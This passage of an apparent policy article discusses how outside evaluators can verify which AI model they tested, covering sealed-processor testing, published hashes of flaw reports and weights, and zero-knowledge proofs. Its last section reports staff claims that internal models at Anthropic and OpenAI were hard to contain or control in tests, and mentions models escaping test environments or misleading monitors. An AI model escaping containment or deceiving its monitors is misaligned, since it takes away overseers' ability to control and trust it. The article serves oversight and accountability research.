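Each side needs something that the other may want to withhold. An evaluator needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, and often needs that version without safeguards, but the owner may not want to disclose the version or provide it unguarded. The owner may also want to watch the test in case someone misuses the unguarded model. But the evaluator wants to hide its questions to keep them out of training data, and questions about cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues note that ARC Prize tested o3 on its semi-private puzzles to avoid exposing its fully hidden ones.

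One proposal uses a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot look into. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions, both encrypted. The sealed area decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed on. The chip also signs a statement identifying the model file, the questions and the program.

This would prove that a particular model got a particular score on questions its developer had not seen during the test, but not that the questions were good or that the developer sells the same model. Everyone would also have to trust the chip. METR instead tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 through an API. Bucknall and colleagues found that current outside testing rarely takes the evaluator's privacy into account.

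### A fingerprint now, the file later

Anthropic has already used a simpler technique for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Describing unrepaired flaws in April would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published a hash of the details and promised to reveal the details after the repairs. If the revealed text matches the hash, Anthropic must have had that exact description by April. The hash proves nothing if Anthropic never reveals the text, and even a match doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without help.

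A developer could do the same with a whole model. On the day of a test, it would publish a hash of the weights, and the testers would confirm that the file they tested had that hash. An independent body would keep a copy. The developer would promise to publish the weights at a fixed point, such as when public models had surpassed the withheld model in every dangerous ability. Outsiders could then repeat the original tests on the same file. They should compare success rates rather than exact answers, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change one word of an answer and, as a result, the rest of it.

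Until the developer releases the weights, the hash is evidence only that it cannot swap in a different model later. Leading developers do not publish hashes of their closed models' weights today, and they have commercial reasons not to promise to release them, even years later.

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that the model with a given hash produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. It could have shown whether Reflection 70B's private API was running the published model. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so the method is impractical for long tests of the largest models.

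### Staff who doubt their own models

The strongest models are now even harder to check than Mythos Preview was in April, when at least some outsiders had published results. On 24 November 2026, Mills of Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed people described models far stronger than the public ones and said these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

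OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

These reports deserve to be taken seriously because they come from two dozen sources, and employees of companies that sell models have a financial reason to want the models released. But nobody has published how often these models escaped from a test environment or misled a monitor, or how that compares with the models on sale. The mathematical proofs from unreleased models are not evidence that anyone can control those models.

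The companies could publish the missing rates for an internal model and a public one on the same tests, which would do little to help competitors build a similar model. METR's staff at Anthropic may be well placed to check Anthropic's figures.
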